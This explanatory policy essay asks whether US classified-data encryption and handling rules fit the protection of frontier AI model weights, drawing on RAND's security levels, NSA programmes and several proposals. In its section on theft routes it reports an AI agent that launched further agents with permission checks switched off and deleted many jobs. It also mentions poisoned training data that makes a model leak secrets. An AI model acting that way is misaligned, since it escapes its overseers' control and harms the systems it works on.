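# Are classified-data encryption standards the right benchmark for protecting frontier AI model weights?

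## Model weights and the rules for encrypting classified data

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model consists of a fixed design, called its architecture, and a very long list of these numbers. To run the model, a computer multiplies the weights, in a set order, by numbers that represent the user's text. A trained model differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights. The weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, which anyone with permission to read it can copy.

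RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights as the asset to protect because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model: the data, the research and the computing time. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only two more things to use the model: its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also gets the weights without the owner's safeguards. Stolen weights, like those that developers release openly, can be run on a person's own machines. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observes that this use of openly released weights is harder to monitor than use through a company's interface.

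Several proposals would have AI companies secure the weights of their most capable models to the standards that the US government applies to classified data. Those standards are a set of separate rules that differ considerably in what they protect and who may use them.

### The file and its copies

A model with one trillion weights takes up about 1 terabyte (TB) if each weight is stored in one byte, or 2 TB at two bytes each. Although this is far larger than a document, a pocket-sized drive can hold 1 TB, and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that much in a little over two hours. RAND still considers the size helpful to defenders because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block.

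There is never just one copy. RAND lists five environments in which a company has to protect its model:

- training, where the weights sit in the memory of many accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and change at every step, while the training program regularly saves a snapshot to storage;
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning it on new data;
- internal deployment, for the company's own staff;
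- public deployment, where the company's servers answer customers' requests;
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

Each environment needs the weights in usable form, and they are only as secure as the least protected copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack route, and considers gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems a precondition for many other defences.

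### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers sort data by what is happening to it. Data at rest sits on a disk or other storage. Data in transit moves over a link between two racks or two continents. Data in use is in a machine's memory and processors while the machine computes on it.

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which is unreadable without a secret key. It works well for data at rest and in transit, because a thief who pulls a disk from a rack or taps a cable gets only ciphertext. Weights in use must be decrypted, because the accelerator has to multiply the actual numbers. The machine that fetches the key and decrypts them is an endpoint. It holds the keys or the decrypted data, so ordinary encryption no longer protects what is on it. A server that answers customers around the clock holds decrypted weights the whole time.

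The government's own rules make the same distinction. One official design for protecting stored data, which NSA (the National Security Agency) describes on its website, covers a device while it is powered off, or while it is on but no user has yet logged in through both layers of encryption. The design no longer guarantees confidentiality once a user has logged in. A machine serving a model spends almost no time in the protected state, unlike a laptop, which is in it much of the time.

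Two techniques are designed to protect data while it is in use. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists it among the methods for which no generally approved solution exists. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data in use from the machine's operator and from other software. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for weights, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

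### The encryption rules, layer by layer

The rules for encrypting classified data are part of a wider set of rules for what the government calls national security systems. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) lists classified networks, weapon systems, GPS, and industrial control systems that the Defense Department owns. NSA's director sets the cryptographic requirements for all of them. Having valuable contents does not by itself make a commercial AI data centre a national security system, and NSA says it does not impose these requirements on anyone else. A company that adopts them today therefore does so voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

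The lowest level of the rules is a list of approved algorithms called CNSA 2.0 (the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite). All of them are public standards from NIST, the US standards agency. AES-256 encrypts the data itself with a 256-bit key. ML-KEM-1024 lets two machines agree on such a key over an open line. ML-DSA-87 makes digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software, and SHA-384 and SHA-512 compute short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. A few more entries cover special cases such as signing firmware. CNSA 2.0 is the third such list, after Suite B and CNSA 1.0 (Jenkins, 2026, *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile*). It is meant to withstand quantum computers, and its deadlines run to the end of 2031.

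The new list changes little for weights stored on a disk. Quantum computers threaten mainly the older methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages. NSA considers the symmetric algorithms, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, to be quantum-resistant already, and it carried them over from CNSA 1.0 almost unchanged. The new list has more effect on the links between data centres. In both cases the assurance rests on mathematics, and someone who has only the ciphertext should have no practical way to recover the data. Anyone may use the algorithms without asking permission.

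NSA notes that security products fail more often through errors in implementation or configuration than through weak algorithms. FIPS 140-3 validation addresses part of that problem. It applies to the cryptographic module, meaning the chip, circuit board or software library that holds the keys and runs the algorithms. A laboratory tests the module against the published standard, and NIST's validation programme certifies it at one of four levels. The higher levels add physical requirements, such as visible evidence of tampering and, further up, erasing the keys when someone forces the module open. A certificate therefore covers only the module, within the boundary its maker declared, and not the system around it. Any vendor may submit a module and any customer may buy a validated one, so an AI company needs no government sponsor for this layer of protection.

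The next category is evaluated commercial products, such as a complete disk encryptor, network gateway or operating system, in which the module is one part. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA manages, publishes a Protection Profile that sets out the security requirements for each type of product. Laboratories test products against the profile under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. According to Stern, US policy has required both the NIAP and the FIPS process for off-the-shelf products in national security systems since 2001. If an agency's preferred product has not been through the process, NSA tells the agency to direct the vendor to get it evaluated, and supplies contract wording for doing so. A private company can buy products that have passed, but this helps AI companies only if a profile exists for the kind of equipment they want to protect.

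The fourth layer of rules covers how to combine products. Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), an NSA programme, allows two independent layers of approved commercial encryption to protect classified data, so that a flaw in one product does not by itself expose the data. NSA's *Capability Packages* contain the approved designs. The design for linking two sites, for instance, puts one encrypted tunnel inside another. Either tunnel may use IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, or MACsec, which encrypts traffic on a local link. Other packages cover mobile devices, campus Wi-Fi, battlefield networks and stored data. All the packages concern data at rest or in transit, and none covers a cluster of accelerators computing on secret data.

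CSfC is a programme for government customers. The typical user is a military service, an intelligence agency or another federal department, which picks products from an approved list and registers the finished system with NSA. An authorising official must also approve the system. NSA describes this official as the person who formally takes responsibility for running it at an acceptable level of risk. An AI company can download and copy the designs, and two nested tunnels from different vendors would be a sensible way to join two data centres. But each design package comes with a classified risk assessment that NSA gives only to government customers, so the company would not see the agency's view of what could still go wrong.

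Type 1 products, the traditional alternative, are encryption devices that NSA itself certifies for classified data and that only the government and its contractors may have. FedTech (2021), a trade magazine for federal technology staff, reports that NSA chooses between CSfC, Type 1 and other methods according to the job. NSA now looks to CSfC first and keeps government-built equipment for customers who already use it or have needs that nothing else meets. It certifies products for classified use only if they are intended specifically for government use or control, and it does not accept direct requests from commercial vendors to validate their products, so an AI company acting on its own behalf has no obvious way into the Type 1 system.

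The first four layers are nested. A CSfC system consists of evaluated products, which generally contain validated modules, which run approved algorithms. Type 1 is a separate way to protect classified data. So "use government-grade encryption" could mean anything from turning on AES-256, which is nearly free, to buying equipment that no AI company can order for itself.

### The handling rules

These layers of encryption limit what an outsider can do with a stolen disk or an intercepted signal, but they don't determine who may read the data after decryption. For that, classified systems have separate handling rules that govern which people and machines may come near the readable version, and in what kind of building. People often conflate encryption rules with handling rules when they speak of "classified-grade" security. The distinction matters for model weights because they spend so much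 of their time decrypted.

A person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know to see classified data. A clearance is the government's judgement, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Only the government can grant one. Need-to-know limits a cleared person to what the job requires, so a Top Secret clearance doesn't give someone access to every Top Secret file.

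The most sensitive intelligence stays inside a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose. The governing directive is ICD 705, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that adapts government controls to AI data centres, summarises the directive as covering perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control and soundproofing. It also covers shielding against stray emissions, known as TEMPEST. Working electronics leak faint radio and electrical signals, from which a well-equipped eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data. Countermeasures include metal shielding and conditioning the power supply. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this leak, because the signals come from the machine as it computes.

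The Defense Department groups its security requirements for cloud services into Impact Levels, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data classified up to Secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online companion to work on security standards for AI, breaks IL6 into four sets of rules: FedRAMP High (the strictest tier of the government's general scheme for approving cloud services), an instruction for national security systems called CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and a set of additions called FedRAMP+. If two of them conflict, the one later in this list takes precedence. All four build on NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls ranging from staff screening to fire protection.

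The two families overlap somewhat. SP 800-53 includes a few controls on cryptography, and operators of national security systems must choose the "NSA-approved" option in them, which NSA explains brings in CNSA 2.0 and the rules on validated products. A CSfC package can also include physical requirements, such as protection against tampering. Still, it is easy to test any particular rule by asking whether it would make a difference to someone who is already logged in to a machine that holds the decrypted weights. A clearance system might have kept that person out, and need-to-know might have narrowed what they could open, but a longer key would have made no difference.

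### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much of this a company needs depends on which attackers it expects. The commonly used framework comes from RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each a rough measure of the people, time and money behind an attack, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The table condenses the definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints them unchanged.

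| | Resources behind the attack (OC) | Typical attackers | Strength of the defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Likely stops them |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | Likely stops most |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Likely stops them |
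| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Likely stops most standard operations |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Could plausibly stop most |

The scale grades operations, so the same country can appear on it twice. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The wording of the security levels also weakens towards the top, from "likely" to "plausibly", and the experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND thought that no company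 could yet reach SL5.

RAND gives each security level a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum, and encryption appears early in these lists. SL1 includes encrypting the weights on a best-effort basis. SL2 adds a managed system for the keys and encryption in transit. Two of the three states of data, at rest and in transit, are therefore covered at a level meant to stop only opportunists. Most of the later measures protect the readable copy: fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and, from SL4 on, confidential computing where it is available. Government standards are single entries in these lists. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the rules for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government data, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High. Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence appears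 only at SL5, alongside a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security.

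## The case for holding AI companies to classified-data standards

A demand for "classified-grade" security can refer to at least four different benchmarks:

1. A minimum list of algorithms. The company encrypts its weights with algorithms from CNSA 2.0, such as AES-256. An auditor can confirm this from the configuration of the company's systems.
2. A duty to buy certified products. The company uses only FIPS-validated modules and evaluated commercial products, perhaps in two layers on the CSfC pattern. The auditor compares the equipment in the racks with the published certificates.
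3. Full equivalence with classified handling. Staff hold clearances, work in accredited rooms and see only what their jobs require, and the cloud servers meet rules such as IL6. The government has to vet the people and accredit the site.
4. Resistance to the same attackers. The company may choose its own measures, as long as they would hold against the foreign intelligence services that classified systems have to withstand. The closest thing to a test is a realistic attack by a skilled friendly team, and even that shows only that this particular team failed.

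A company can meet one benchmark and fail another. It could run approved algorithms on certified hardware while hundreds of employees can copy the decrypted file. In principle, it could also use uncertified chips and still keep a state attacker out.

### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely read version of the case in "Lock Down the Labs", a 2024 chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wants air-gapped data centres (with no connection to outside networks), guarded like the most secure military bases. All research staff would work from a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. They would hold clearances, take regular integrity tests, accept limits on their freedom to leave and know only their own part of the project. Running any code would need sign-off from several people, and NSA or a similar body would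 keep trying to break in. He would apply these rules to the clusters that serve models as well as those that train them.

Nearly everything on that list is a handling rule, but encryption comes up twice. Aschenbrenner asks for new advances in confidential computing and hardware encryption, though he warns in a footnote against relying on them alone, because attackers regularly defeat hardware encryption through side channels (information leaked by, for example, a chip's power use or timing). He also wants AI companies to meet the general requirements of "TS/SCI networks", which carry Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Those networks are national security systems, so NSA's cryptographic rules would also apply. His benchmark is full classified handling. He offers the list as a sample of what would be necessary, says he has no background in government security, and refers readers to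 RAND's 2024 report for a proper account.

A year later, Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, reached a similar position in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks. He sorts models into three tiers according to traits such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, including weights. High-risk models would get "something closer to military-grade governance": government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold is also asking for classified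 handling, but the classification system he proposes does not yet exist, and he names no encryption standard.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the five security levels, proposes a federal programme of two to three years that would make SL5 achievable. The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether any model needs them, an approach Nevo calls optionality. Some of those tools would come from classified government work. Agencies would release anti-tamper and emission-control technology that they have been reluctant to share, and NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems. But the precedent for screening staff is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, and the research agencies would fund confidential computing hardware suited to AI. The proposal includes encryption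 and handling, but its benchmark is whether security measures can defeat the most capable attackers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, borrows from nuclear safety and weapons procurement. It would give federal agencies and the national laboratories six months to publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the companies while models are under development, with full access to check that the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. Suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would face testing and disclosure duties like those for new weapons. The paper contains no rule about encryption or classified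 data. Its benchmark is closest to resisting attackers, since the examiners would judge whether the protection works. However, the required level of protection would depend on the model's hazard rather than the thief's strength.

The fifth proposal is *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by the law and policy site Just Security. In it, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision. Their argument concerns who is responsible for protecting the weights, so a president could accept it and still choose any of the four benchmarks.

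| Proposal | Encryption or handling rules | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Mostly handling; encryption as one layer | Full classified handling |
| Arnold | Handling | Full classified handling, under a new classification system |
| Nevo | Both, plus new technology | Resisting the same attackers |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Neither by name; safeguards to be set by hazard level | Closest to resisting the same attackers |
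| Feldman and colleagues | Thesis concerns responsibility | Compatible with any of the four |

People who want AI companies to meet classified standards mostly mean the guards, clearances and isolated networks, or simply the resulting level of security. None of the first four proposals in the table uses a list of algorithms or certified products as its benchmark. Encryption standards are single items in longer programmes, as they are in RAND's lists of measures and in the SL5 Standard.

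### The argument in six premises

The strong version of the argument concludes that companies should protect the weights of their most capable models by the rules for classified data. No single proposal sets out every step. Put together from all of them, the argument needs six premises:

1. Hostile states want model weights as much as they want classified secrets.
2. The regime for classified data resists such states.
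3. Companies can apply the regime to weights without stopping their work.
4. A company that passes the regime's checks is actually protected.
5. The regime closes the routes by which someone would steal weights.
6. No alternative does better.

How much of this argument a proposal needs depends on what it recommends. Requiring AES-256 as a minimum needs very little of it, because so cheap a measure is worth taking even if attackers can still use every other route to the weights. Treating classified handling as sufficient needs all six premises, because a company that reached that standard would then stop improving its security. Nevo's proposal doesn't depend on existing rules already working or on trust in certificates, but it does require showing that it is possible to build a working AI data centre from which even the strongest attackers can't steal.

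### What states want

Proponents mostly cite cases involving code and methods. Aschenbrenner describes the US indictment of a Google employee who pasted the company's AI source files into the Notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's systems didn't detect this at the time. Arnold cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. Both are good evidence of a desire to steal technology, but neither shows a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

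The first premise began as a forecast. In 2024 Aschenbrenner didn't think existing weights were worth much to a state. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China, and he considered the unpublished training methods more urgent to protect. He expected that to change once a model could do AI research, because a thief could then put copies of it to work immediately.

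The case for holding AI companies to classified-data standards looks stronger at the end of 2026. The NSA warned on December 2 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). An intelligence service with a copy of one of these companies' models might be able to repeat the discoveries and use them to attack those systems.

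Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering its models from February to July, gives another reason to expect more attempts. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that AI companies are checking their customers more carefully and making it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers. Each of these steps makes it harder to get a model's abilities without its safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive. Anthropic also expects the number of places to attack to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies.

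This supports the claim that states want weights a lot. It is harder to say whether they want them as much as war plans or the names of agents, but for most purposes the argument only requires that they want weights enough to mount the kind of operation that RAND puts in its top two categories.

### The government's record

Proponents who claim that the classified regime resists such operations rely mainly on what only governments can do. Aschenbrenner lists intense vetting of employees, the threat of prison for leaking, physical protection for data centres, and the NSA's knowledge of how state attackers work. He also cites an unnamed expert who thought that China would probably still get the weights if they were its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits.

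That is one person's guess about a project that nobody has tried. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect, and his examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an air-gapped nuclear programme. Neither is a good test of the rules for classified data, because the clearance files sat on an unclassified personnel system and the nuclear programme belonged to another country. They do show that a government can fail to protect things it cares about, even with an air gap.

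A better test would compare the number of attempts to breach classified systems with the number that succeeded, but agencies have strong reasons to keep both secret. The premise therefore rests more on authority and institutional experience than on measured results. It may well be right, because an organisation that has faced foreign intelligence services for decades presumably knows things that a software company doesn't. But even the best defence anyone has may still not work, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder the top operations.

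### The Los Alamos transfer

The best evidence that frontier AI is compatible with classified rules comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where the weights of OpenAI's o3 model were installed on a classified network in 2025. A company can therefore hand over a finished commercial model, and a classified site can run it on its own machines for its own staff.

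The laboratory's example proves much less about training. The laboratory received a finished file, whereas a training run keeps producing new versions of the weights while researchers watch it, fix faults and revise the code. The researchers also depend on a great deal of outside software, which Aschenbrenner would strictly limit. Copying a completed model into a secure site avoids these difficulties.

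Serving a model to the public differs even more from classified use. A classified network serves a small group of cleared people, while a commercial service has to accept text from strangers and send answers back. The servers holding the decrypted weights therefore need some path to the internet, however narrow and well guarded. A company that moved its only copy of the weights into a network like the one at Los Alamos would have no public product.

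The transfer also did not make o3 harder to steal. OpenAI still kept other copies on ordinary commercial systems to serve customers, and a thief could target those instead of the copy at Los Alamos.

Nevo's plan has the same limit. Construction would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not carry out the main stage of training. These sites would test components, host sensitive government work and, in an emergency, secure any model that proves dangerous after training. Full-scale facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's laboratories. Nevo, one of the leading advocates of classified-grade protection, states outright that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. No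 one has yet shown, then, that such protection is feasible for the full range of a company's work.

Proponents also accept that the standards would slow the companies' work. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown could hurt a company that accepted it alone, but if every American company accepted it, the country would still move at 90% of its former speed and would keep a lead instead of losing all of it to theft. This is a good reason to bind all the companies at once. But the 10% is only an illustration, and he doesn't estimate how much the SCIFs and air gaps on his list would slow the work. If the true figure were 50%, his argument would be much harder to defend.

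### Passing the checks and closing the routes

The proposals are more cautious than the argument they support about treating a passed check as proof of protection, since each calls for testing that would be unnecessary if a certificate were enough. Aschenbrenner asks for continuous break-in attempts by the NSA or a similar organization. Nevo wants the quarterly exercises to use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and genuine insider credentials, and would make companies fix critical findings quickly. The embedded examiners in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would test the safeguards themselves, following the model of federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

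*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a control failure outside weight security. From May 2025 until April 2026, all traffic from the company's human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that are supposed to block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The traffic included some 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An auditor who read only the written policy would presumably have missed the failure for all eleven months.

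The difference between encryption and handling matters most for the fifth premise, about routes of theft. Nevo reprints RAND's table of attack routes, which has nine groups. Approved algorithms and certified products help against a few of the entries, such as weaknesses in the encryption itself, wiretaps and the theft of a storage device. Handling rules address many more, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and break-ins, and the TEMPEST rules deal with leaks through stray signals. Such leaks are a real threat to AI hardware. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing an attack that works out a small AI model's architecture from only the power its hardware draws.

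The rules for classified data fit other routes in the table less well, including flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that cause a server to run an attacker's code, and rebuilding a model from its answers. Two incidents in Anthropic's report also fall outside those rules. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic closed the hole on the day it found out. No one reached the weights, but the contractors didn't need them to use the model.

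The other case involved an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave it an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. The company discovered these agents only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The classified system grants clearances to people and has no established equivalent for software that acts with an employee's access, though the need-to-know principle would at least support giving the agent less access.

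### How well companies protect weights today

The main support for the last premise, that nothing else does better, is the weakness of current practice. Nevo explains that the market won't fix this by itself, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen or sabotaged model could cause, and it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to Faisal, the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter. Level 3 is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". EconoTimes' *Anthropic and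 OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says the level describes each company as a whole, not any particular model.

Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outside assessor can miss defences that a company doesn't advertise. But an assessor can also miss holes, so the lack of access doesn't show that the rating is too low. Reuters also could not independently verify the newspaper's report, so the exact level should be treated with some caution.

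The broader finding deserves less, because Anthropic had already said much the same thing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's current protections, called ASL-3, are designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They explicitly don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop either group. A 2025 version of its safety policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, which describes the people who work with the weights as part of their jobs.

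The same appendix lists ten controls that Anthropic does use:

- limits on how much data can leave its network;
- approval by two people for access to weights;
- a list of the only programs allowed to run;
- physical security keys for logging in;
- authorisation of individual devices;
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be;
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts;
- division of the network into separate segments;
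- central monitoring for unusual activity;
- refusal of privileged operations from unapproved locations.

The public version lists ten controls but withholds caveats on six of them, without saying which six. Encrypting the weights is not one of the ten. Anthropic very probably does encrypt the weights, but the controls it listed concern who can access the unencrypted copy and how fast someone could transfer it out.

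Rosen's recommendations have the same emphasis. She told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

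These arguments make a strong case that companies need better protection, and a reasonable case that they need the government's help to get it. They give less support to the rules for classified data as the best form of that help, because so far we have compared those rules only with companies' current practice, which is easy to improve on. Aschenbrenner himself points to quantitative trading firms, which have no classification system but keep secrets that could be given away in an hour's conversation. He thinks private companies could probably reach that standard by themselves, and that it would be enough against ordinary economic espionage, but he sees no private solution against a state's full effort. A harder test would compare the classified rules with a standard designed for weights from the start, with the same attackers in mind.

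## Whether weights and classified documents face the same threats

The rules for classified data developed around documents, such as reports, plans and messages, that a limited group of people needs to read. The first two premises of the argument for extending these rules to AI companies are that states want weights as much as they want classified secrets, and that the rules keep states out. Even if both are true, the rules may suit weights badly, because a thief would steal weights and documents in different ways.

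### Six differences

In the table, "too strict" means the classified rules guard against a threat that poses little danger to weights. "Too weak" means the rules leave weights mostly unprotected against a real threat.

| Property | Classified document | Weight file | Classified rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Kilobytes to megabytes | 1 to 2 TB for a trillion weights | Too strict |
| How much must leak to do harm | Sometimes one line | Most of the file | Too strict |
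| How long it must stay secret | Often decades | Probably a few years | Too strict |
| Who needs it | People, who have to read it | Many machines and very few people | Apt for people, too weak for machines |
| Constant computation | No | Yes, whenever the model is in service | Too weak |
| Paying customers | None | Possibly millions of strangers | Too strict about connections, too weak about answers |

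The soundproof walls of a SCIF protect discussions of war plans, but they don't protect model weights, which are too large to leak by speech. A spy can memorise a page of plain text or repeat it over the phone. A 1 TB weight file is as large as about 300 million such pages, at about 3 kilobytes each. Reading a trillion weights aloud at one per second would take more than 30,000 years.

The amount that has to leak to do serious harm matters even more. Suppose one page of a 200-page file names an agent inside a foreign ministry. Whoever reads that page can have the agent arrested, and the other 199 pages hardly add to the damage. But a thief who copies 1% of a trillion-weight model, or about 10 gigabytes, can't get a single sensible sentence out of it, because a language model passes text through a long series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Training could fill in the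 missing 99%, but that would probably cost nearly as much as training a new model. People guarding weights can therefore tolerate small leaks that would be unacceptable for classified documents, as long as the leaks don't add up.

Small leaks can add up because a finished model's weights don't change from day to day. A steady leak of 32 kilobytes per second, less than a video call uses, would carry out a 1 TB file in a year. The thief may not need every byte, since models usually still work well with each weight rounded to four bits, which shrinks a trillion weights to 0.5 TB. Any limit on outgoing data therefore has to count the total over months.

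Weights lose their value faster than classified documents, which US rules generally declassify automatically after 25 years, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a rival could match today's $200 million model with around a twentieth of the computing, or roughly $10 million worth, even if chips got no cheaper. A spy agency that recorded encrypted weights today and broke the encryption in the 2040s would have an obsolete model. A model that could help someone build a weapon is an exception, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and it stays dangerous until comparable abilities are freely available.

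The need-to-know principle fits weights better than documents. A classified report is useless unless somebody reads it, so every reader could leak it. People can use a model without reading its weights, since researchers and customers need the model's answers and engineers need to start, stop and repair the machines that hold it. A company could therefore aim for a system in which no employee can copy the weights. But the decrypted weights may sit in thousands of accelerators at once, and the official encryption designs don't cover that.

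Customer access is the hardest thing to fit into a classified network. Classified networks have filtering gateways that pass selected data to less secure networks, but these are better suited to reviewed files and fixed-format messages than to millions of free-form answers a day. The rules for classified networks also contain little about what outsiders can learn from a model's answers.

### Small secrets that matter

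A few things in an AI company are much more like the page with the agent's name than the weights are. One is the key that decrypts the weights. An AES-256 key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a sticky note, and someone who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it. The government's rules for hardware that holds keys suit this case because they are meant for short secrets like this one.

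Another is a small update to a model the thief already has. Developers sometimes store the results of fine-tuning in a separate file, called an adapter, which can be less than 1% the size of the full model. A thief who has the original weights can combine them with the adapter to get the improved version. This matters mainly after a first theft, or when a company has built on a model that anyone can download.

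The most important case is a short description of a training method. A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is about what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Some of these fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others, including some of the most valuable, are very short. Participants in the study's workshop said that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

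Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, without any research, whereas a stolen insight can improve the models the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who learned of the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on. An insight is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, unless the thief can sell it to someone who has them. So a state with a strong AI industry may well prefer the insight, while a state or criminal group without one would prefer the weights.

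The study lists 44 attack routes in the same nine groups that RAND used for weights in 2024. Most carry over from the earlier list. The six new ones are:

- former employees;
- drawing information out of staff in conversation;
- looking over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the organisation;
- surveillance from inside it;
- poisoned training data that causes a model to collect insights and give them away.

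Nearly all the additions exist because people can see, remember and talk about an idea. The 20 experts in the study ranked human spying as their top concern. They also rated several routes as feasible for amateurs, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These are expert ratings, not a count of real thefts, but the reasoning behind them is hard to fault, because an idea short enough to explain in a conversation can be leaked that way.

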